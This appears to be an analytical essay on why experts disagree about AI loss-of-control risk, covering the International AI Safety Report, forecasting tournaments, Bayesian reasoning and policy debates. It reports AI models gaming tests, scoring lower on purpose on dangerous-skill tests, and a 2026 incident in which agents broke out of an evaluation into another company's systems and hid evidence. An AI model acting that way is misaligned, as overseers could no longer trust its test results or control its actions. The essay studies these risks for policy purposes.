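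It is hard to predict from such cases how more capable systems will behave. In the 2025 edition, Bengio reports that training with human feedback has greatly reduced some forms of misalignment, such as offensive answers. But more capable systems seem more likely to find and exploit mistakes in the feedback.

Some researchers instead use mathematical models, which suggest that most goals are easier to achieve without an overseer who can interfere. A machine built only to fetch coffee, for example, would do its job more reliably if nobody could switch it off. Some key models treat every lesson a system could draw from its training as equally likely. This assumption is clearly false, because developers have a lot of influence over which goals a system learns, but it's unclear how much the results depend on it.

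The dispute about deployment concerns the importance of the systems an AI works with, the resources it can access, and the actions people authorise it to take. An agent with access to a cloud account can rent servers, for example, while a customer service chatbot cannot. Competition may tempt companies to loosen limits on what AIs can access and do. Some sceptics expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour before it does serious damage.

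This last dispute is partly about what people will choose to do, so research on AI models can't settle it. In the interim version, Bengio wrote that different views on several AI risks often come from different expectations about what society will do to limit them. An expert may therefore give a low probability of catastrophe because she expects strict safeguards. Her estimate wouldn't be evidence that the safeguards are unnecessary, and we can't tell from most of the surveys how many of the low estimates assume such safeguards.

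The need for all three conditions also helps explain why experts' estimates can differ so widely. Suppose one expert gives each condition an 80% chance, assuming the others hold, and another gives each a 30% chance. Their estimates for each condition differ by a factor of less than three, but their overall probabilities are 51% and 2.7%, which differ by a factor of 19. Experts can also reject the scenario for unrelated reasons, since rejecting any one condition is enough.

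### What the writers treat as agreed

Every edition of the International AI Safety Report treats it as settled that the AI systems of its time could not cause a severe loss of control. The first two editions say that experts broadly agree on this, while the 2026 edition states it as its own finding.

The International AI Safety Report also treats it as settled that the relevant capabilities are improving. Bengio told Transformer at the launch of the 2026 edition that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". By then, models regularly recognised when they were being tested and found loopholes that let them score well without doing the task. In some experiments, models scored lower on tests of dangerous skills after researchers told them a high score would lead to restrictions.

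Evaluators rely partly on tests to conclude that current systems are harmless. If models behave differently when they detect a test, a good result is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it was a few years ago.

Finally, the 2025 edition argues that preparation may have to begin before anyone knows whether the danger is real. If the risk is substantial, people will need a lot of time to solve the technical problems and build the capacity to evaluate and govern AI. If progress is also extremely fast and misaligned systems often appear well behaved at first, waiting until the risk is clear might leave too little time. In the same passage, Bengio reminds officials to consider the cost of preparing and the possibility that the risk never materialises.

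People in both camps can accept this claim because it is conditional. A sceptic who puts the risk at one in a thousand can agree that people would need years to prepare if the danger were real. Whether those years of work are worth doing depends on how probable the danger is, which is what the experts disagree about.

### No probabilities and no headcount

No edition of the report gives a probability for loss of control or the share of experts in each camp, so "some experts" could mean a twentieth of the field or half of it. The 2026 edition cites six publications for the view that extinction is plausible and four for the view that it isn't, but a count of selected sources doesn't measure how many experts hold each view.

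The report's writers worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on numerical forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but for loss of control they list the lack of detailed uncertainty estimates as a gap in the evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, has a separate section on assessing this risk. In the interim version of the report, Bengio cautioned that expert opinion can offer guidance but cannot replace research, which may be one reason the writers never took a poll.

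The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, handles this more strictly by giving its authors fixed definitions. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. Authors also state how confident they are in a finding, based on separate ratings of the strength of the evidence and the degree of agreement.

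Those two ratings correspond closely to the difference between lack of certainty and lack of consensus. By IPCC standards, a statement about the likelihood of loss of control would probably get "limited evidence, low agreement". It might not include a probability, because IPCC authors normally give one only when their confidence is high. But readers would see that the evidence is thin and that the experts are divided, without having to infer this from a sentence about varying opinions.

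The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report describes some experts as thinking loss of control "likely" and others as giving it a "modest" likelihood, but it attaches no numbers to either word. One reader could take "modest" to mean 1% and another 20%, and they might support very different policies while believing they had accepted the same finding.

### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report says officials face an "evidence dilemma". If they act early on weak evidence, their measures may prove useless or harmful and be hard to remove. Waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed to the risk. The 2025 edition adds that a sudden jump in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk.

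AI changes faster than researchers can study it. Collecting and assessing evidence about a system takes time, developers keep much of the relevant information secret, and test results often fail to predict how a system behaves in real use. By the time researchers have good evidence about one system, companies may have moved on to newer ones that the evidence doesn't cover.

The writers finished the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report on 5 December 2024. Before it came out the following month, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning, which Bengio had thought was out of reach. He added a note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the writers assessed its risks.

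The dilemma arises from uncertainty, so it would remain even if every expert agreed that the evidence was weak. Disagreement makes it worse because officials then can't be sure how weak the evidence is. The International AI Safety Report describes two possible mistakes without estimating how harmful or probable each one is, so the dilemma doesn't favour either side.

The 2025 edition mentions two kinds of rules that may make the choice easier. One kind requires particular safeguards once new evidence of danger appears, which amounts to setting the trigger of a precautionary rule in advance. The other requires developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it, which shifts the burden of proof to them.

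The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body that the United Nations General Assembly established in August 2025, has since described the same problem. Its preliminary report of 1 July 2026 warned that policymakers need robust evidence but that it is hard to produce such evidence as fast as the technology advances, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that science "cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase.

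That claim is weaker than it sounds, because scientists can't give such a guarantee for many other technologies either. The two bodies also share some of their leadership, so they are not fully independent sources.

### What happened after February 2026

The 2026 edition uses evidence published before December 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Busch and colleagues, 2025), a short update issued between the two full editions, covers technical safeguards and risk management. No other update seems to have appeared since February 2026, and later events have made parts of the chapter on loss of control look dated.

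The International AI Safety Report says that long-term autonomous operation "is not yet feasible". Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents fail at longer tasks, lose track of their progress and often can't adapt to unexpected obstacles. They also report that agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a human about half an hour, and that the length of the tasks agents could manage had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

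METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures this length as a "time horizon", which is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its running list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the true figure is unclear. The UN panel put the doubling time for these horizons at four to seven months.

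This evidence makes it harder to argue that AI systems can't work alone for long, but it doesn't show that they could escape human control. A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, and in these tests nobody is trying to stop it. Time horizons also don't measure whether a system would act against its overseers or what access people would give it.

The unauthorised actions by AI agents that companies disclosed from July 2026 onwards are relevant to all three disputes. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal evaluation of their hacking skills. The UN panel made this case the subject of its first thematic brief in September. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief as finding that the agents tried to cheat on the evaluation,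 a goal nobody had assigned them, and went to extreme lengths to hide the evidence. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (Bengio, 2026) says that agents from leading companies have acted "against instructions".

Researchers had long warned that control could fail if three factors came together: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio states that all three came together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory". The Report's experts disagree about these same three factors.

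The break-in shows that agents are capable of getting out of a restricted test environment and into another company's computers. The laboratory studies in the Report had mostly used simulated targets, so a sceptic could reasonably doubt that the results would apply to real ones. That doubt is now harder to maintain, though resisting a determined effort to regain control would take much more capability than hacking a company.

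It is less clear what the case reveals about how AI systems tend to behave. The panel's default interpretation is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more serious concern is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. If so, making agents more capable won't solve the problem and could make it worse, because they would pursue bad goals more effectively.

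But the goal in this case was narrow. In El Cronista's *UN*, Nick Moës of The Future Society and Adam Gleave of FAR AI attribute the absence of a major catastrophe so far either to chance or to the models' very specific objectives. A sceptic could answer that current training tends to produce specific objectives, so the outcome would be less a matter of luck. Settling this would require knowing what goals future systems will acquire, which the break-in doesn't show.

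On deployment, the brief reports simultaneous failures in network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring and response. This counts against the view that monitoring will reliably catch dangerous behaviour in time. However, the Hindustan Times article *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* suggests that the evaluation lacked guardrails by design, so the case may not be typical of how companies deploy their products. People also eventually stopped the agents.

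Whether the break-in was a loss of control depends on the definition. The UN panel uses the term for any situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system, and the break-in arguably qualified while it lasted. It did not meet the Report's definition, because regaining control was possible and, as far as is known, not extremely costly. Bengio goes further than either body, saying in The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that, in his own opinion, humanity is losing control of AI.

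The Report's finding that current systems can't cause a severe loss of control may still be true, but it has less support than it had in February. Bengio and colleagues based it partly on the fact that worrying behaviour had appeared only in rudimentary forms and in laboratory settings, which is no longer the case. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refuses to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

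## Why the experts disagree and whether evidence brings them closer

The International AI Safety Report traces the dispute over loss of control to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will deploy them. It doesn't explain why two people who have read the same research can have such different expectations. They may define catastrophe differently, know different things, have different models of how AI will develop, start from different assumptions or face different incentives. More research would help a lot with some of these causes and very little with others.

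### Different definitions

Surveys get very different numbers depending on which harms they count, and the informal term "p(doom)" causes similar confusion in public debate. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) explain that the term typically means the probability of human extinction this century. They distinguish this from the probability of extinction once transformative AI exists, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Suppose someone thinks such AI has a 40% chance of arriving this century and a 25% chance of killing everyone if it does. Her p(doom) is then 10%, leaving aside other routes to extinction. If she quotes the 25% and a colleague with identical views quotes the 10%, they will appear to disagree.

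Better questions can remove this kind of disagreement without any new evidence about AI, but it accounts for only part of the gap. The sceptical and concerned groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration answered the same precisely worded question, and their final medians still differed by a factor of more than 100.

### Different information

Some experts may be unworried because they have never studied the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for evidence of this by emailing a survey to 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who replied (about 10%), two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from the Cambridge fellowship that also supported Field's study.

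Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this view AI as a controllable tool. In the other cluster, AI as an uncontrollable agent, people who thought advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control also tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

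The two camps overlap. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

Field also asked how well people knew concepts from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that AIs with very different goals would adopt similar subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but in the detailed results that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) The respondents who knew least about such concepts were the least concerned. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AIs that are more capable than humans, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AIs off,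 compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. That may be true, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to study the subject, which would produce the same correlation between familiarity and worry. Joining a community such as a safety fellowship, where people learn the vocabulary and share the worry, would produce it too.

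Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that AI risks are overstated, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Much of the pattern could come from the sample's safety researchers, who know such terms because they need them for work. There were only about ten of them, and their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics.

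The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine-learning concepts than the others. If we take the first correlation to show that ignorance causes scepticism, we could take this one to show that ignorance of machine learning causes concern. People can also know an argument without knowing its name. Fifty-one percent of respondents expected advanced AI to develop self-preservation drives, though most were unfamiliar with the term for the reasoning behind that claim.

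An experiment within the survey tested cause and effect more directly. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short readings, including a warning about misaligned AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention catastrophe. Participants then rated the statements again. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. This is only weak evidence against the idea that sceptics just need to hear the case, because the readings took under five minutes and only 87 people continued past them.

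Kestin and Soares found a much larger effect at their Harvard event. Of the 15 attendees who had known only a little about the topic, 60% gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one. But they had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so we can't infer that sceptical AI researchers would react the same way. Before the talk, attendees' estimates did not correlate significantly with their familiarity with the topic, which also differs from Field's result.

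Teaching can remove disagreement that comes from missing information. To find out how much disagreement would remain, we need to look at people who have studied both sides for longer than an hour.

### Two attempts at persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 experts and superforecasters went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The institute rewarded both accurate predictions and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* adds that teams competed for money and that the organisers hoped combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce a consensus.

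Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that AI experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 12% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave 0.38% and 2.13%.

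Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants, perhaps including some of the supposed AI experts, had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. The institute designed its adversarial collaboration partly to test this criticism. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the collaboration worked.

The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, came from the tournament and had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were safety researchers and other researchers with knowledge of AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's position.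 The institute paid them by the hour for up to ten hours a week.

| | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median estimate, before and after | 0.10%, 0.12% | 25%, 20% |
| Mean estimate, before and after | 0.54%, 0.46% | 28.4%, 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and none raised them. But three of the six said this was because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. Much of the slight convergence between the groups therefore came from the news rather than the debate.

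Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked each side for the other's best arguments, the answers mostly matched what the other side had written. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning and thought it would be very hard to kill everyone. The sceptics knew that the concerned group thought alignment was an unsolved technical problem and that commercial incentives would make developers careless.

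The result is limited because the institute chose sceptics who had already kept their estimates below 1% through a four-month tournament, so they may be unusually hard to persuade. A machine-learning researcher who has never thought about the subject might still change her mind after some reading, as Field's explanation predicts.

Adversarial collaborations also often leave the participants' beliefs largely intact. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers projects across many subjects. About 34% of the researchers reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

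### Different models of how AI will develop

Participants in the adversarial collaboration also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100. They and the institute came up with about 250 ideas. For the most promising ones, they estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the answer was "yes". A good crux needs both a large effect on the estimate of catastrophe and a reasonable chance of happening.

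The table gives medians for six of the questions. (Each median may come from a different person, so the figures in a row need not fit together exactly.)

| By 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: catastrophe if yes, if no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: catastrophe if yes, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25%, 22.8% | 1% | 1%, 0.1% |
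| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6%, 32.4% | 3% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| Superforecasters as a group revise their views on AI risk | 30% | 28%, 16.7% | 5% | 1%, 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40%, 18.9% | 2% | 0.2%, 0.12% |
| Progress towards technologies that could cause extinction | 40% | 25%, 25% | 20% | 0.75%, 0.19% |
| US economic growth averages more than 4% | 25% | 25%, 25% | 10% | 0.1%, 0.1% |

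The two groups mostly cared about different questions. The concerned participants wanted to know whether alignment research was succeeding, while the sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of AIs actually seeking power. Economic growth, which people often discuss as a sign of approaching danger, made no difference to the median person in either group.

One of the best questions for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of two participants whose estimates of catastrophe were 0.2% and 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found the three abilities, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic only slightly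 more. If they didn't, it would shrink to about 19. The pair's combined forecast for a "yes" was about 22%, so on average the gap should shrink by only about one point.

Answering this question is expected to reduce disagreement mainly because the concerned group would become less worried if nothing alarming happened. A discovery of dangerous abilities might temporarily drive the experts' estimates further apart, which matters to anyone waiting for them to converge.

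The two groups' long-term forecasts were similar in some ways. Both thought AI would very likely outperform humans cognitively in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 (median 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). They also gave similar chances, 30% and 40% respectively, of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within a thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a large fall in human well-being. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2045, while the sceptics expected this to happen in about 2450.

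The sceptics expected robotics and the adoption of new technology to cause long delays. They also saw no reason why an AI's goals should include getting rid of people when so many other goals are possible. Their opponents replied that an AI could act without robots, through people or computer systems, and that it might kill humans as a side effect of pursuing something else.

Researchers can test these models to some extent, because they make different predictions about events before 2100. But experts don't always agree on what an event would mean. The median estimate of the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics. Across both groups, ten people said such growth would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Some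 thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others saw it as evidence that dangerous AI was coming.

Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that any single question they tested could explain roughly 5–10% of the disagreement. They didn't ask how people would react to several surprising answers together, which might have a larger effect.

### Different priors

A prior is the probability someone gives to a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence. The sceptics tended to base theirs on the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which made the rapid end of humanity seem very unlikely. The concerned participants tended to base theirs on what happened to other species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. Both starting points are defensible, and no experiment could show which comparison is right for AI.

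We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much evidence would overcome such a difference. We convert each probability into odds, then multiply the odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose two people start from the groups' final medians, 0.12% and 20%, and agree on how strong every piece of evidence is.

| Shared evidence | Sceptic | Concerned person | Gap in percentage points |
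|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 |
| 100 times likelier if there will be no catastrophe | 0.0012% | 0.25% | 0.25 |
| 100 times likelier if there will be a catastrophe | 10.7% | 96.2% | 85.4 |
| 10,000 times likelier if there will be a catastrophe | 92.3% | 99.96% | 7.6 |

Strong reassuring evidence would bring these two close together almost immediately. Alarming evidence of the same strength would first drive them much further apart, and only extremely strong evidence would make them agree that catastrophe was coming. The METR question showed the same pattern, and it appears here even though both people interpret all the evidence in the same way.

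Consistency also limits how much a sceptic can expect to change her mind. If she gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance, she can't give more than a 10% chance to later raising that to 1%, since 10% of 1% is 0.1%. So if a list of questions barely changes the sceptics' estimates, that doesn't show that they are stubborn.

More research would reduce disagreement from priors if it produced enough shared evidence, but the evidence would have to be very strong.

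### Different incentives

Karger and colleagues say the lack of movement in the tournament would be puzzling if the participants had been ideal reasoners, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when nobody will be able to embarrass them by checking the forecast. Participants who strongly believed in AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They also overestimated how much long-range risk from AI other people would predict.

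Incentives could explain this pattern, but the pattern isn't strong evidence that they do. Someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous after 2040 would also make ordinary forecasts for 2025 and alarming ones for 2100. Sceptics face little accountability either, because if humanity does go extinct, nobody will be left to penalise the forecasters who gave extinction a tiny probability.

Employment might matter too. In Field's survey, industry researchers were the most likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, and safety researchers the least likely. Each group's view suits its job, but people also choose jobs that suit their views, so the survey can't show how much the job influenced the view.

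Further experiments on AI models would not change these incentives. Researchers might change them by collecting opinions anonymously, rewarding near-term accuracy and asking experts to disclose their funding. But no payment scheme can directly reward an accurate forecast for 2100 soon enough to matter to most forecasters.

### Whether the better forecasters are more worried

If one side had clearly predicted events better, officials could give its long-term estimates more weight. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts.

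Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

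Across the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The institute found no significant correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views of any long-term risk. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend.

The results on AI weaken the case of sceptics who argue mainly that progress will be slow. They are much weaker evidence on the separate question of whether advanced AI would kill people. In the 2023 collaboration, the median sceptic put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% whether or not AI became much better at coding by 2030, so many sceptics evidently had other reasons for their low estimates. The results also cover only four measures, which is a small sample. The tournament's next large set of questions will resolve in 2030.

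### Evidence since 2023

The adversarial collaboration ended more than three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Its sceptics had said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory, and the break-in was one, of a kind. But the break-in doesn't settle the METR question, which requires evaluators to conclude that AI models can do all three things it lists "in the wild". One of the three is evading deactivation, and people did eventually stop those agents. Even a clear "yes" to that question would have raised the sceptics' median only to 1%, by their own forecasts.

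Repeated surveys are weak evidence of whether experts have changed their views since then. AI Impacts contacts a new group of authors each time, so a change in who answered could explain the small rise in its mean estimate after 2023. LEAP questions the same panel repeatedly, which is a better way to track changes in opinion. If it repeats its 2026 catastrophe questions, the answers could show whether the most and least worried members are getting closer together.

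### What disagreement among informed people shows

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two rational people share the same priors, and each knows the other's probability for a claim, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, their probabilities must be equal. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* says this result may have little relevance to real disputes, particularly because real people have different priors. Still, when informed experts go on disagreeing, at least one of Aumann's assumptions must be false. The experts might have different priors, reason badly, or doubt that the other side's estimates are honest and rational.

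Philosophers have argued about what someone should do after discovering such a disagreement. They call two people epistemic peers if they have equally good evidence and are equally good at assessing it. In 2007, David Christensen gave the example of two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, with one getting $43 and the other $45. He argued that if they have been equally reliable in the past, each should become much less confident, and neither can dismiss the other's answer just because it differs. The same year, Adam Elga defended a similar view, called the equal weight view.

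Thomas Kelly replied that this gives too little weight to the original evidence. Suppose one peer assessed the evidence correctly and the other made a mistake. On Kelly's view, the disagreement gives both of them some reason for doubt, but the one who made the mistake should revise her opinion more, and the one who reasoned well may be entitled to stay closer to her original opinion.

If Elga and Christensen are right, and the two camps in the AI debate are peers, then both are probably too confident. On Kelly's view, one camp could be entitled to keep roughly its current level of confidence. But this would not help an official who can't assess the arguments herself, because she would first have to know which camp had reasoned well.

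Elga also noticed that people in complicated disputes often don't regard their opponents as peers. Two people who disagree about abortion, for example, usually also disagree about many related moral questions, so each thinks she has good reason to consider the other's judgement poor. The participants in the adversarial collaboration treated each other in much the same way. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered said that their estimates wouldn't change at all if most of the five leading alignment researchers halved theirs. Yet for the median sceptic, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would change their minds.

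An independent record of accuracy could justify this selective trust, but the tournament's results so far don't give either camp good grounds for treating the other as less reliable about long-term risk. They don't prove that the camps are equally reliable either, because short-term accuracy may be a poor guide to judgement about the year 2100.

The number of experts on each side is also less informative than it looks. Agreement among a hundred people would be strong evidence if they had reached the same estimate independently, but much weaker evidence if they had read the same essays and taken their estimates from the same few colleagues. Both camps in the collaboration said they would watch closely for changes of mind among people they already trusted, so many members' opinions are probably not independent.

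## The argument that no consensus means no case for action

Some people conclude from the disagreement among experts that governments have no case, or no case yet, for acting against AI catastrophe. Their argument has three premises:

1. A government should restrict an activity to prevent a harm only after someone has established that the activity threatens to cause it.
2. Nobody has established such a threat until the qualified experts broadly agree on it.
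3. The experts do not broadly agree that AI threatens to cause a catastrophe.

According to this argument, governments should not restrict AI to prevent a catastrophe, at least until the experts agree. The legal scholar John McGinnis came close to this position in 2022. Druzin and colleagues quote him as contrasting the certain benefits of AI with a danger on which there is "no consensus", and advising regulators to wait until they know more.

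The third premise is true in that experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, but most survey respondents consider one possible. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, that governments should act only if experts agree.

### Who relies on it

Clear examples of this argument from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, because most people who oppose regulation give other reasons. When the Trump administration revoked several AI policies in January 2025, its executive order cited barriers to innovation and the need to keep the United States ahead. Someone could support that order even if every expert agreed that AI was dangerous.

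Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) advises policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent problems because AI with general intelligence seems remote. This advice rests on a forecast rather than on expert disagreement, and the forecast contradicts what Brookings describes as an AI industry consensus that such systems are only years away. The forecast has also held up poorly. In July 2025, Brookings saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician. Ten months later, METR's tasks were already too short to measure Claude Mythos Preview reliably.

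The closest match to this argument from AI researchers is a reply to a one-sentence statement of May 2023, in which many leading figures in the field said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied that the possibility of superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people at almost any cognitive task, is "far from a consensus view". They also cited the diversity of viewpoints as a reason not to make extinction a priority.

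But they relied mainly on the claim that extinction is very unlikely. They argued that an AI would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and that people would have many chances to intervene during the long transition to a fully automated economy. They also wanted some research on the danger to continue. Like most sceptics, they treated the lack of consensus as one part of a larger argument.

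### Certainty, agreement and the default

In its simplest version, the argument is that governments should wait because expert disagreement means the risk is unproven. The Rio clause rules out lack of proof as a reason for delay, and Druzin and colleagues apply this principle to AI. They argue that divided scientific opinion does not excuse governments from acting, because conclusive evidence might arrive too late to be useful. They compare AI with the climate negotiations of the early 1990s, when scientists were less sure than they are today that people were warming the planet. Robert van Lierop, Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations, said in 1991 that small island states could not wait for proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

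A more careful opponent of regulation could answer that she is asking for consensus rather than certainty. She wants experts to agree only that AI poses a threat at all, and the Rio clause applies only where there are "threats". Whether she is right depends on how much evidence is needed before a conjectured danger counts as a threat.

Anyone who argues that governments should not act without expert consensus has to explain why leaving AI alone should be the default. Experts haven't agreed that advanced AI will be safe either, so someone could use the same reasoning to argue that companies should not build it until experts agree that it is safe. Disagreement alone doesn't show which default is right.

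Three better arguments for not restricting AI by default are that disputed estimates give us no information, that the state may not restrict people on grounds they can reasonably reject, and that contested alarms usually turn out to be false and expensive.

### Whether disputed estimates tell us anything

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both contributed to the International AI Safety Report, make the most thorough case against relying on these probabilities. They ask how we would react if they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land on Earth within ten years. We would ask for their evidence. They argue that a probability needs justification, and that forecasters have only three ways to provide it: induction, deduction and personal judgement.

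Induction means estimating a probability from similar past events. A car insurer estimates a customer's risk from accidents among similar drivers, and its estimates might vary by 20% or so depending on which drivers it counts as similar. For political events, such as a country leaving the euro, the choice of comparison is much more arbitrary. For extinction from AI, forecasters have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

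Deduction requires a reliable model of how the event would come about. Asteroids are the exception among existential risks, because astronomers have such a model. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and physicists can estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. The nearest equivalents for AI are estimates of how much computing power a human-level system would need, which assume that it would need about as much as a brain. Even if that assumption were correct, the estimates wouldn't show whether people would lose control of the system.

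That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which they cite, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Among the superforecasters, the upper quartile was only 1%, and the lower quartile was too close to zero to see on the graph. The forecasters' written reasons were mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as an AI cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

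Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record could not show whom to trust either. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does too, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. They forecast separate sets of events whose true probabilities are evenly distributed between 0 and 1. By the logarithmic score, a common measure of accuracy, it would take about a hundred million forecasts before we could be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better.

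The number is so large because the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and luck on all the others hides the difference. A test designed to catch this kind of error would need far fewer forecasts. If it used 1,000 events whose true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1%, about five should happen, but the second forecaster would expect ten, so researchers would have a good chance of catching her exaggeration. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call such errors "simply empirically undetectable". But a test of this size couldn't check estimates of one in a million, and skill at judging other rare events might not carry over to AI.

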